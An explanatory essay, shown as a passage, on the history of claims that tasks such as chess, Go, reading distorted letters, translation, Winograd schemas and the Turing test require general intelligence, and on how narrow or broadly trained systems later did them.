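# Which tasks require general intelligence? The record of predictions, and whether work can be automated without superintelligence

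## What does it mean for a task to require general intelligence?

A task requires general intelligence if only a machine with something like the full range of human abilities could do it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since the 1950s about which tasks these are and which a special-purpose program could manage. At various times, well-informed people have said that chess, translation, driving and ordinary conversation require general intelligence. If a job does require it, nobody can automate that job without building a machine that could do most other jobs too. Otherwise a more limited machine is enough, and a good deal of human work could be automated without building a machine that rivals the human mind.

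A *narrow system* can do only the single task or small family of tasks it was built or trained for. A chess program, for example, has no way to take in a request to book a flight. A *general system* can do, or quickly learn, tasks across most domains, and many researchers call such a machine artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Generality comes in degrees. The glossary of LessWrong, an online forum with a strong focus on AI, places large language models (programs trained on large, varied collections of text) partway along the scale because text covers so many subjects.

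Two other terms often appear in the same arguments. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks. A *takeoff* is a rapid rise in AI ability in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The ordinary meaning of "general" includes neither. A machine with the breadth of a competent office clerk would be general but far from superintelligent.

### The analogy with NP-completeness

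The best-known AI programs of the 1980s were expert systems, each made up of some 300 to 15,000 hand-written rules about one small field. Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, reviewed them for political scientists and found that they could work well in situations their programmers had foreseen but failed suddenly in others, with no common sense to fall back on. Understanding ordinary text seemed to be a different kind of problem, since a text can be about anything. Mallery called it "AI-complete" and credited the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo, who used it for problems as hard as making computers as intelligent as people. Erik Mueller had already used the term in his 1987 doctoral thesis, *Daydreaming and Computation*, where he called daydreaming another AI-complete problem because anyone who solved one of these problems could solve all the rest.

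Montalvo's model was NP-completeness, a concept from the theory of computation. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as whether some route visits every city on a list within a given distance. The theory compares problems using *reductions*. *Towards a Framework for Comparing the Complexity of Robotic Tasks* (2022) explains that problem A reduces to problem B if a black box that answers B would let you compute the answers to A. B is then at least as hard as A, provided the extra computing is fast. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

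Mueller's remark makes the same claim about intelligence, but the claim needs reductions to support it, and almost nobody supplied them. To show that vision is AI-complete, someone would have to explain how a machine that sees perfectly could serve as the working part of a machine that gives legal advice. Mallery's report bases the term "AI-complete" only on its resemblance to "NP-complete", though a few pages later it cites David Chapman's proof that a general form of planning for several goals at once is NP-complete.

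People came to use the term "AI-complete" more loosely. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, explained it as "just too hard", gave vision and natural language as examples, and said that all attempts to solve them "so far (1993)" had failed. The 2003 text repeats that sentence with only the year changed. According to LessWrong's *AI-complete*, people still use the term mostly to convey how hard a problem is.

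On a mailing list for logicians, McCarthy (2007), in *AI-completeness*, wrote that the notion of AI-completeness was worthwhile "even though no-one has proved anything to be AI complete". He proposed as a candidate the problem of deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. A machine that could do this, and also find examples for statements that something exists, could solve any problem that first-order logic can express. But no algorithm can decide validity in every case. Shipman (2007), in *AI-completeness*, replied that the problem is therefore AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in AI, but is complete only if human thinkers can compute things that no ordinary computer can, because an intelligent being must be able to solve a complete problem.

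Shipman's own suggestion was writing bestselling novels, because even humans find it very hard. This argument relies on difficulty and includes no reduction. Another member of the list, Harris (2007), in *AI-completeness*, felt it would be "cheating" to solve an AI-complete problem with a very large neural network. The definition contains no such rule, but Harris's unease suggests that some people wanted solutions to these problems to provide an explanation of intelligence as well as a working machine.

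### Two attempts to supply the reductions

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, tried to define AI-completeness mathematically. They extended the Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, by letting it consult a human, whose answer to a question counts as a single step. A problem's complexity then has two parts, the work the machine does and the work the human does. This model let them define reductions between problems and sort problems into classes.

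A program for reading scanned pages needs help in proportion to the length of the text if it asks a person about every letter, but only a fixed amount of help if it learns from one batch of labelled letters and then reads alone. Measuring progress in AI by how much the human share of the work shrinks is more informative than classing tasks as "complete" or "not complete". But the model doesn't describe how the person arrives at answers, so it can't be used to tell whether the same ability lies behind answers about pictures and answers about sentences, as anyone who calls vision AI-complete is claiming.

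Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, set two conditions for an AI-complete problem: humans can solve it, and a fast procedure can convert any other AI problem into it. The Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to tell whether it is a person or a machine, is supposed to meet both. As *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) restates the conversion, the judge puts the problem to the machine as a question during the test. This works for an ideal test with no limit on time or subject, but not for a five-minute contest in which the judge asks about the weather. It also doesn't settle whether driving or translation is AI-complete.

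*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) examines a claimed proof that no practical method could learn human-like behaviour from examples. The claimed proof treats that behaviour as a distribution over the pairs of situation and response that one would observe in people. Nobody has a mathematical definition of this distribution, and without one no reduction involving it can be proved, though one might still test the relation empirically. This difficulty applies equally to proofs that a task needs general intelligence.

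### Three claims and two errors

Without proofs, "this task requires general intelligence" is a prediction, and people use the sentence for at least three different ones.

The *necessity claim* is that only a general system can do the task. One narrow system that does the task refutes the claim, if it meets the claim's standard. In the Jargon File's version of the vision problem, the machine must see as well as a human, so a system that only reads postcodes would not refute the claim. Success by a general system does not prove the claim, because a general system can also add up a column of figures, which does not require generality.

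The weaker *evidence claim* is that doing the task is a good sign of generality. This depends on how much more often general systems succeed than narrow ones. Suppose nine in ten general systems would pass some test and only one in ten narrow systems would. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system is general by nine. One success by a narrow system does little to weaken the claim, but a run of them refutes it. Engineers can produce such a run by building narrow systems to pass the test, so a task can lose its value as evidence from one decade to the next. Once nine in ten narrow systems pass as well, a pass no longer changes the odds that a system is general.

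The *timing claim* is that the task will be automated only once general AI arrives. An earlier success would refute it, though it is hard to agree on that date. The necessity claim implies the timing claim, because a task that only general systems can do cannot be automated before such systems exist. But the timing claim could be true without the necessity claim, because a narrow system might be able to do the task even if human engineers never work out how to build it and a general AI has to write it.

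All three are less clear-cut because generality comes in degrees. If a language model does the task, someone who believes the necessity claim can still say that the task needed a fair amount of generality, though not as much as humans have. That may well be true, but it is a different claim from the original.

Any count of famous failed predictions will make the believers in AI-completeness look somewhat worse than they were, because some outcomes are easier to notice than others. Forecasters *overrate* a task when they call it AI-complete and a narrow system then does it, and *underrate* a task when they call it easy and it proves hard. People notice when a machine succeeds at an overrated task, while an underrated task produces only missed deadlines, which people forget. No event marks a correct claim that a task requires general intelligence. It simply remains unrefuted, like the sentence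 in the Jargon File.

### The learner and the program it learns

Whether a success counts as narrow depends on what we count as "the system", which is less obvious with machine learning than with hand-written rules. Scott Alexander (2021), in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learns board games by playing against itself. It starts with the rules and an untrained neural network. The network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the moves the search favored and the actual results of the games.

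After enough rounds of this, the trained network plays Go superbly and can do nothing else. DeepMind also applied the learning algorithm that produced it to chess and the Japanese game shogi, and it reached champion strength at each. "Narrow" describes the trained network exactly but fits the algorithm less well, because the algorithm can learn a whole class of games. Alexander points out that the algorithm still could not learn to invent rockets, because a program cannot practice rocket design by playing against itself many times and observing its mistakes. He concludes that the algorithm is neither "infinitely narrow" nor "infinitely general", and expects learning algorithms to move along that scale in steps.

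Attributing a Go program's intelligence to the system that learned the game, rather than to the trained program, does not show that Go requires general intelligence, because a learner confined to games with fixed rules and a clear winner is still far from general. But people do disagree about whether intelligence lies in having a skill or in being able to learn it. François Chollet, for instance, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so under his definition, having a skill is little evidence of intelligence.

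### Does "general" have a fixed meaning?

All of this assumes that "general" picks something out. Two papers from 2026 deny that it does so in the way people suppose.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* against the usual practice of using humans as the standard for general intelligence. In their view, evolution fitted people to a limited set of tasks, and people feel general because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is not good at chess compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no one has enough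 of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Yann LeCun, one of them, had earlier proposed a thought experiment, quoted in Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. LeCun imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres in a fixed, random way. All the information still reaches the brain, but he is sure the child would never learn to see as well, because the brain is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring points of the image. Nobody has run the experiment, but such wiring is the kind of built-in specialisation that the argument needs.

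Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also fill gaps in what humans are able to do. They emphasize learning speed, which can be measured, but "important" is hardly better defined than "general".

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the point formally. A claim of generality has to name a family of tasks, a distribution μ that specifies how often each task comes up, a score Π for performance, and a budget B of computing, memory, data and time. The generality of an agent A is then its average score over the tasks τ drawn from that distribution:

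$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}[\Pi(\tau, A; B)]$$

Suppose a system scores 1 on board games and 0.1 on office correspondence, and its generality is its average score across tasks. The same system's generality is 0.91 if nine tasks in ten are board games and 0.19 if nine in ten are office correspondence. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI is undefined, rather than false, if it doesn't state a distribution of tasks.

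Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make a system stop qualifying as an AGI. How much this matters depends on what "small" means. If each task is scored from 0 to 1 and only one task in a hundred changes, the average score can move by at most 0.01, so only a system close to the pass mark could drop below it. If every task changes slightly, as when someone rewords all the questions, a brittle system may fail completely.

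How we define a term can also settle questions that look factual. Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Under this definition, humans don't qualify, AGI and superintelligence become the same thing, and the debate over how fast a takeoff would be "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions". That conclusion depends on his definition of the word "general", and a machine with only human breadth could still be built first and be able to take over many jobs.

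One can still claim that a task requires general intelligence without an absolute notion of generality, but only by specifying the details Majumdar leaves open. "Translation is AI-complete" would then mean that no system can translate to a given standard, within a given budget, unless it also reaches a certain score on a specified set of other tasks, weighted in specified proportions. A single system that met the translation standard within the budget but scored lower on the other tasks would refute the claim.

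## Which supposed tests of intelligence fell to narrow programs?

Chess was for decades the leading candidate for a task that requires general intelligence. In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, called it the intellectual game par excellence. They wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". A machine that could only play chess eventually beat the world champion. Narrow programs later beat the best players of the board game Go, and learned to read the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated visitors.

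### Why researchers chose chess

Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old AI forecasts to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck that explains the early researchers' belief. According to the history, the first AI researchers thought that certain great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere and then apply them to other fields. Feigenbaum and McCorduck add, with hindsight, that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and how many brilliant people play chess badly, which was already evident in 1958. If people can excel at chess without excelling at other things, a chess machine need not have other abilities either.

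Chess also had practical advantages for researchers. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended the expensive computer time he spent on it by calling chess the "drosophila" of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed for their experiments. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces the choice partly to the game's exact rules and clear result, and partly to the culture around it. Many of the mathematicians who worked on computer chess were keen players. The chess world already had a notation that turned old games into data, a numerical rating scale and regular tournaments, so programmers could show every year that their programs had improved. Researchers working on language had no such measure. These advantages are not evidence that chess draws on the whole of human intelligence. If anything, they suggest that it does not, because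 exact rules and a clear measure of success make it easier to engineer a program for one task alone.

*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published text of an address that Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. In it he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He also predicted that, by the same deadline, computers would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics found beautiful, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. He was extrapolating from a handful of programs, including one that found proofs of theorems and another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and he warned that successful examples were "still very few".

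### How Deep Blue played chess

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had published the basic method for computer chess in 1950. The program lists every legal move, then every legal reply to each move, and so on, building a tree of possible continuations. With about 38 legal moves at each *ply* (one move by one player) and some 84 plies in a typical master game, the whole tree is far too large for any computer, so the program stops at a chosen depth. It then scores the positions at the ends of the branches with an *evaluation function*, a formula that counts the pieces (one point for a pawn, nine for a queen) and adds points for good placement. The higher the score, the better the position is for White.

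The program works backwards from there. At each point where White is to move, it takes the highest score among the available moves, and where Black is to move it takes the lowest, assuming that each player will choose their best move. This rule, called *minimax*, gives a score to every move the program could make now.

*Alpha-beta pruning* reaches the same answer as a full search with much less work. Suppose the program, playing White, has established that move A leaves it one point ahead. It turns to move B and finds that Black's first reply brings the game level. Black may have an even better reply, but move B is already worth zero at most, so the program drops it without examining the other replies. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for IBM's Deep Blue, writes in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that to look 12 plies ahead in chess, a program would have to search about $10^{19}$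 positions without pruning and about 4 billion with it. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions per second, the unpruned search would take roughly 1,600 years and the pruned one 20 seconds.

Deep Blue owed this speed to 480 custom chips. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, recalls that one of his original goals for an earlier machine was to see what would happen if he made an existing type of chess computer a thousand times faster. Its evaluation function was probably no better than a middling amateur at judging a single position, but searching deeper made up for this. In measurements on brute-force programs, which examine every move, searching one ply deeper added 200 to 300 rating points, enough to win about four games in five. Shannon had expected such a program to be "both slow and a weak player" and preferred a selective search that would follow only the promising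 lines, as people do. But in two decades of trying, programmers never got a selective program past the level of a typical keen tournament player.

On 11 May 1997 Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, so Simon's forecast came true thirty years late. The match most clearly refuted a forecast by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, which was the necessity claim in its plainest form. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. The programs that could, he suggested, would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

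The computer scientist Ernest Davis found Hofstadter's speculation far-fetched even in 1979, as he recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. He wrote the review after an earlier match, in 1996, which Kasparov won. Davis pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't answer even simple questions about chess, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop now on a black square could ever reach a white one. Still, he thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. That ability was not enough for Kasparov to win the rematch a year later. Davis had allowed for that possibility, but held that someone who can reason abstractly would remain far more creative and adaptable than a machine that can't. That may well be true, but it concerns tasks other than chess.

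Newell, Shaw and Simon can be partly defended. As Ensmenger notes, they wanted a program that simulated human thought and made good moves for the right reasons, and Deep Blue was not such a program. John McCarthy complained in 1997 that the field had behaved like geneticists who spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing: "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". But if only a machine that thinks like a human player could have taught us anything about the human intellect, then beating the champion was the wrong test. Shannon wrote in 1950 that a chess machine would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their concept of thinking, an early description of the AI effect.

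### Go

After Deep Blue's victory, many people objected that its builders had solved one narrow problem, and proposed Go as a better test. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (The New York Times, 1997), published less than three months after the match, explained why Deep Blue's method would fail at Go. A Go player has about 200 possible moves on average, against 35 in chess, so looking ahead four plies (single moves by either player) means considering 1.6 billion positions in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Even with pruning, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 plies ahead in Go.

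The other obstacle was the evaluation function. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning in chess, but counting stones or territory is of little use in Go, because a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. Strong players recognise patterns that they find very hard to put into rules. David Fotland, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, gave it about 1,100 such patterns and called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go fan, said that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans, "maybe even longer". The article added that a victory over a human champion would be a sign that AI was starting to become as good as human intelligence.

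A program beat a top Go professional in a match in 2016, 19 years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* reports that AlphaGo, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, won all five games against the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and four of five against Lee Sedol in March 2016. In May 2017 it won a match against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world.

AlphaGo overcame both obstacles as AlphaZero later did, by using neural learning to determine which moves to try and who is winning, but it used a separate network for each task. DeepMind first trained the *policy network*, which proposes moves, to predict human players' moves in games from an online Go server, then improved it through play against versions of itself. The *value network* evaluates positions. Demis Hassabis explained in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game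 Still Gives AI Trouble* that the policy network reduces the number of moves to consider, and the value network lets the search stop long before the end of the game.

A procedure called *Monte Carlo tree search* combines the two. Each round starts from the current position and follows a path down the tree, favouring moves that have scored well so far and moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the path reaches a new position, the program scores it using the value network and a quick simulated game played to the end. It includes this score in the average for every move along the path. After many rounds, AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most often. DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2016 that AlphaGo had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

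Computing power still mattered a great deal. Brundage (2016) points out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, more hardware than anyone had previously reported using for Go. On a single machine with one graphics processor, it would have been only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. DeepMind also put 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than had worked on most earlier Go programs.

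The experts of 1997 were largely right that a program needs something like a strong player's eye for patterns to play Go well, and AlphaGo's networks supplied it. They were wrong to think that a machine with this ability would be close to human intelligence in general, because the judgement engineers built into AlphaGo applied only to Go. The chess forecasters had been wrong about what the game itself required. They assumed that a machine could not play well without human-like judgement, but a fast enough search could replace most of it.

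### Distorted letters

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to tell people from programs. For years, most were a few warped letters on a cluttered background. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues set out the theory in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003). They took the idea from cryptography, where a code is secure as long as nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem efficiently. A CAPTCHA relies on an unsolved problem in AI instead, and anyone who writes a program that reliably passes the test can use it to solve that problem.

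Von Ahn and colleagues, unusually for people who called a task hard for AI, did supply a reduction. But it was only to one problem in image recognition, and solving that problem would bring a machine no closer to giving legal advice. They also used "hard" to mean only that no current program could solve the problem and that AI researchers agreed it was difficult. They thought they would gain either way, since a CAPTCHA that programs couldn't solve would keep them out, and one that they could solve would mean progress in AI.

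Programs broke the first CAPTCHAs almost at once. In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, matched the shapes of letters against stored examples and read 92% of the single-word puzzles Yahoo used. They read only 33% of a harder kind with several overlapping words, but that is still enough for an attacker who can try again. Two years later Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft found that trained neural networks were better than people at recognising single distorted letters. Programs still had trouble finding where one letter ended and the next began, so designers started crowding the letters together.

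Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google removed that step as well, in a paper they first released in 2013. They had built a neural network to read house numbers in street photographs. It learned from a very large number of labelled examples to read all the characters at once, without first cutting the image into pieces. Trained on CAPTCHAs, the same kind of network correctly read 99.8% of the hardest category of reCAPTCHA, Google's own version of the test.

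Website operators could test visitors by asking them to read warped letters, even if nobody believed that this requires general intelligence. The test relied only on a version of the evidence claim, that whoever passes is probably a person. Attackers could make money by building programs that made this claim false.

### Famous errors and forgotten forecasts

A list of famous failed predictions also leaves out the people who were right, such as anyone who said in 1990 that a chess computer would win by calculating quickly, because their predictions did not become famous.

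Some people made sound forecasts about these tasks. In his 2007 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hsu predicted a champion Go machine within ten years. He was right about the date but wrong about the method, since he expected the machine to search more than 100 trillion positions per second. *Forget chess*, from the chess site ChessBase, likewise called it far more likely that number-crunching would succeed at Go before anyone managed to simulate human intuition. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. About a year before the match with Lee Sedol, Michael Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

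After AlphaGo's first victory, people at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had thought such a result was at least a decade away. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, had said something like this. Brundage, who had publicly disagreed with Coulom beforehand, knew of no rigorous survey of experts and thought the claim arguably rested on cherry-picked opinions. But Brundage's own examples have a similar weakness, because he named forecasters after the result had shown them to be roughly right.

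Famous predictions also change as people repeat them. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", and writers often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser found that Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This makes it less clear that he meant a machine with the full range of human abilities, although "any work" is still a strong phrase. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contains at least one clear error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

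Ensmenger mistakenly presents Hofstadter's remark "I used to think chess required thought" as a response to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, but cites a newspaper article from 1996, the year before that victory. Hofstadter had changed his mind after a match that Deep Blue lost.

Measuring how reliable such predictions are requires a list fixed before the results were known. Simon's four predictions of 1957 come fairly close, since he made them all at once, though they might be less famous if the chess prediction had come true on time. By 1967 no computer was chess champion, and none had proved an important new theorem. The other two are hard to score, because Simon did not say which critics had to admire the music or how to count theories in psychology. In the emails published as Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called the four predictions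 "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again. This plays down the errors in his dates. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) treats Simon's address as a sign that the most expert and imaginative people in a field may underestimate its difficulties, but adds that excessive optimism in 1957 doesn't prove later optimism wrong.

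Selection matters much less to whether the claims about chess and Go were true. Deep Blue would refute Hofstadter's claim that top-level chess requires general intelligence however many people shared it.

### What a champion program still gets wrong

A program can beat every human at a game and still misjudge positions that a beginner understands. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is rated about 3700, more than 800 points above the highest rating any human has reached. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but cannot break through the barrier protecting Black's king. Chess players call this a fortress. Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game, so people quickly see that the position is a draw. But Stockfish scores it as a win for White until its search comes within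 reach of the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

This happens because the search follows one sequence of moves after another to a limited depth, and at the end of each the evaluation still counts White's extra pieces as an advantage. A person can reason about all the sequences at once by noticing that nothing White does will ever change the situation. Leela Chess Zero, which relies much more heavily on a neural network, does no better on these positions.

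One commenter on the essay explains that a narrow program could detect fortresses with existing methods, but that Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it holds up in a long series of games the program plays against itself. Fortresses are rare, and detecting them has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks a slightly weaker version of Stockfish could fix the problem. The essay's author replies that the flaw is more fundamental, since people can solve some composed chess problems a couple of hundred moves long because every move is forced, while the number of side branches overwhelms a computer.

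Both may be right, but neither point helps a human who has to play against Stockfish. Its developers select for winning games, and they value understanding chess as people do only when it wins more games. Any gap in that understanding hardly matters for a job that consists entirely of winning at chess. It would matter in work where mistakes in rare cases do the most harm, or where someone has to explain the decision afterwards.

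| Task | Prediction | Date solved | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Simon and Newell, 1957 address: a computer will be champion within ten years | 1997, thirty years late | Minimax search with pruning, at 200 million positions per second |
| Chess | Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958: a successful machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect | 1997, by a machine that could only play chess | The same |
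| Chess | Hofstadter, 1979: only generally intelligent programs will beat everyone | 1997, by a machine that could only play chess | The same |
| Go | Hut, 1997: perhaps a hundred years or more | 2016, after 19 years | Policy and value networks guiding a tree search |
| Go | Hsu, 2007: within ten years, by brute force | 2016, on time | The same, with far fewer positions than he expected |
| Reading distorted text | Von Ahn and colleagues, 2003: a hard AI problem, usable for security | Simple versions in 2003, the hardest reCAPTCHA text by about 2013 | Shape matching, then neural networks trained on labelled images |

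## Which tasks were solved by broadly trained models?

The programs that beat the best chess and Go players could do nothing else. In language, programming and mathematics, the systems that matched skilled people were mostly *broadly trained models*, each trained on very varied data and used for many tasks. Someone who called these tasks AI-complete would have predicted roughly this result. But the same thing would have happened if narrow systems could also do the work and the companies with the most computing power preferred to build broad ones. The best evidence for deciding between these explanations is how well narrower systems did on the same tasks.

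### Translation and the box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, worked on machine translation in the 1950s and came to think that its main goal was out of reach. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued this with a short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator has to know which, because other languages use different words for them. Every competent reader picks the playpen without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

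Many researchers hoped that context would resolve ambiguous words. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had argued that anyone who could see enough words on either side of an ambiguous word could work out its meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers, who know from outside the text that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen but small enough to fit in a playpen. Word associations can't replace this knowledge, because a program that chooses the writing pen whenever the word "inkstand" appears nearby gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

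When colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge, Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he thought hardly worth discussing. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same. He admitted that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare, and might not occur at all in some scientific articles. But as long as they occur sometimes, a person has to check the machine's output.

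Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". Oettinger (1963) broadly agreed with his critique.

Unlike most people who have made a necessity claim, Bar-Hillel gave a reason. He was right that translation requires knowledge of the world and the ability to draw inferences from it, but wrong about how a machine could acquire them. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) includes a critique of the "overestimation of statistics", but later systems acquired much of what he thought they would lack by learning statistical patterns from huge amounts of text.

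The neural translators of the 2010s were specialised systems. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, in a paper mainly about translation. They trained one version on about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences. Each layer of the network updates its representation of a word using a weighted mixture of the other words, with weights computed from the words themselves. Google's announcement gave the example "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", and a second version ending in "too wide". In French, "it" has to be *il* when it means the animal and *elle* when it means the street, and the Transformer translated both correctly. A person who understood the sentences would choose by knowing that streets don't get tired, which is the kind of knowledge Bar-Hillel had in mind.

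In 2018 a team at Microsoft reported that its Chinese–English system had matched professional translators on sentences from the news. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) then found that raters preferred the human translations more strongly when judging whole documents than when judging single sentences. Large language models, which can take in a whole document at once, have since overtaken most of the specialised systems. In the main annual translation contest of 2024, general models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished at or near the top for most language pairs. Tower, a language model that Unbabel had trained further for translation, also did well. Current models also interpret "pen" as a playpen in Bar-Hillel's story, but the story is so well known that they may have learned the answer from discussions of it.

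Narrow systems could translate single news sentences about as well as professional translators. For longer texts, which depend more on context and knowledge, the best systems have been language models, some with extra training in translation.

### Winograd schemas

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test built from ambiguities like the one about the tired animal. It was meant as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a chatbot can get by on jokes and evasions. One item reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and asks what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Every item has two versions that differ by a word or phrase in this way, so a program that overlooks the difference gets only one of them right. The test also excludes items that can be solved by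 word association, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", which is too easy because pills cannot be pregnant.

At a competition in 2016, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, far short of the 90% needed for the main prize. Two years later, Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and chose the version that language models rated as more probable, which was right about 64% of the time. In 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues paid people online to write about 44,000 new problems of the same type. They used these to train RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large collection of general text, and it then solved 90% of the original schemas. OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 88% in 2020 without this extra training.

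In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, accept that programs had beaten the test but deny that they had acquired common sense. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues had tested models that had not been trained on similar problems, and counted an item as solved only if a model got both versions right. Under these conditions, RoBERTa and its contemporaries did about as well as chance. Much of the 90% therefore came from training on tens of thousands of similar problems. The test had lost its value as evidence of generality in the same way as the CAPTCHA, although here the winning system needed a broad model as its starting point.

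### The Turing test

Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a machine from a human after five minutes of questioning. In 2014 a scripted chatbot fooled 10 of 30 judges at an event in London while posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad English and ignorance. This met Turing's threshold, though the chatbot was as narrow as any chess program.

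*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a harder test. Each judge held two five-minute typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, then said which was the person. Judges would choose a machine indistinguishable from people half the time. The participants were students in San Diego and paid participants recruited online. When the models were told to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36%.

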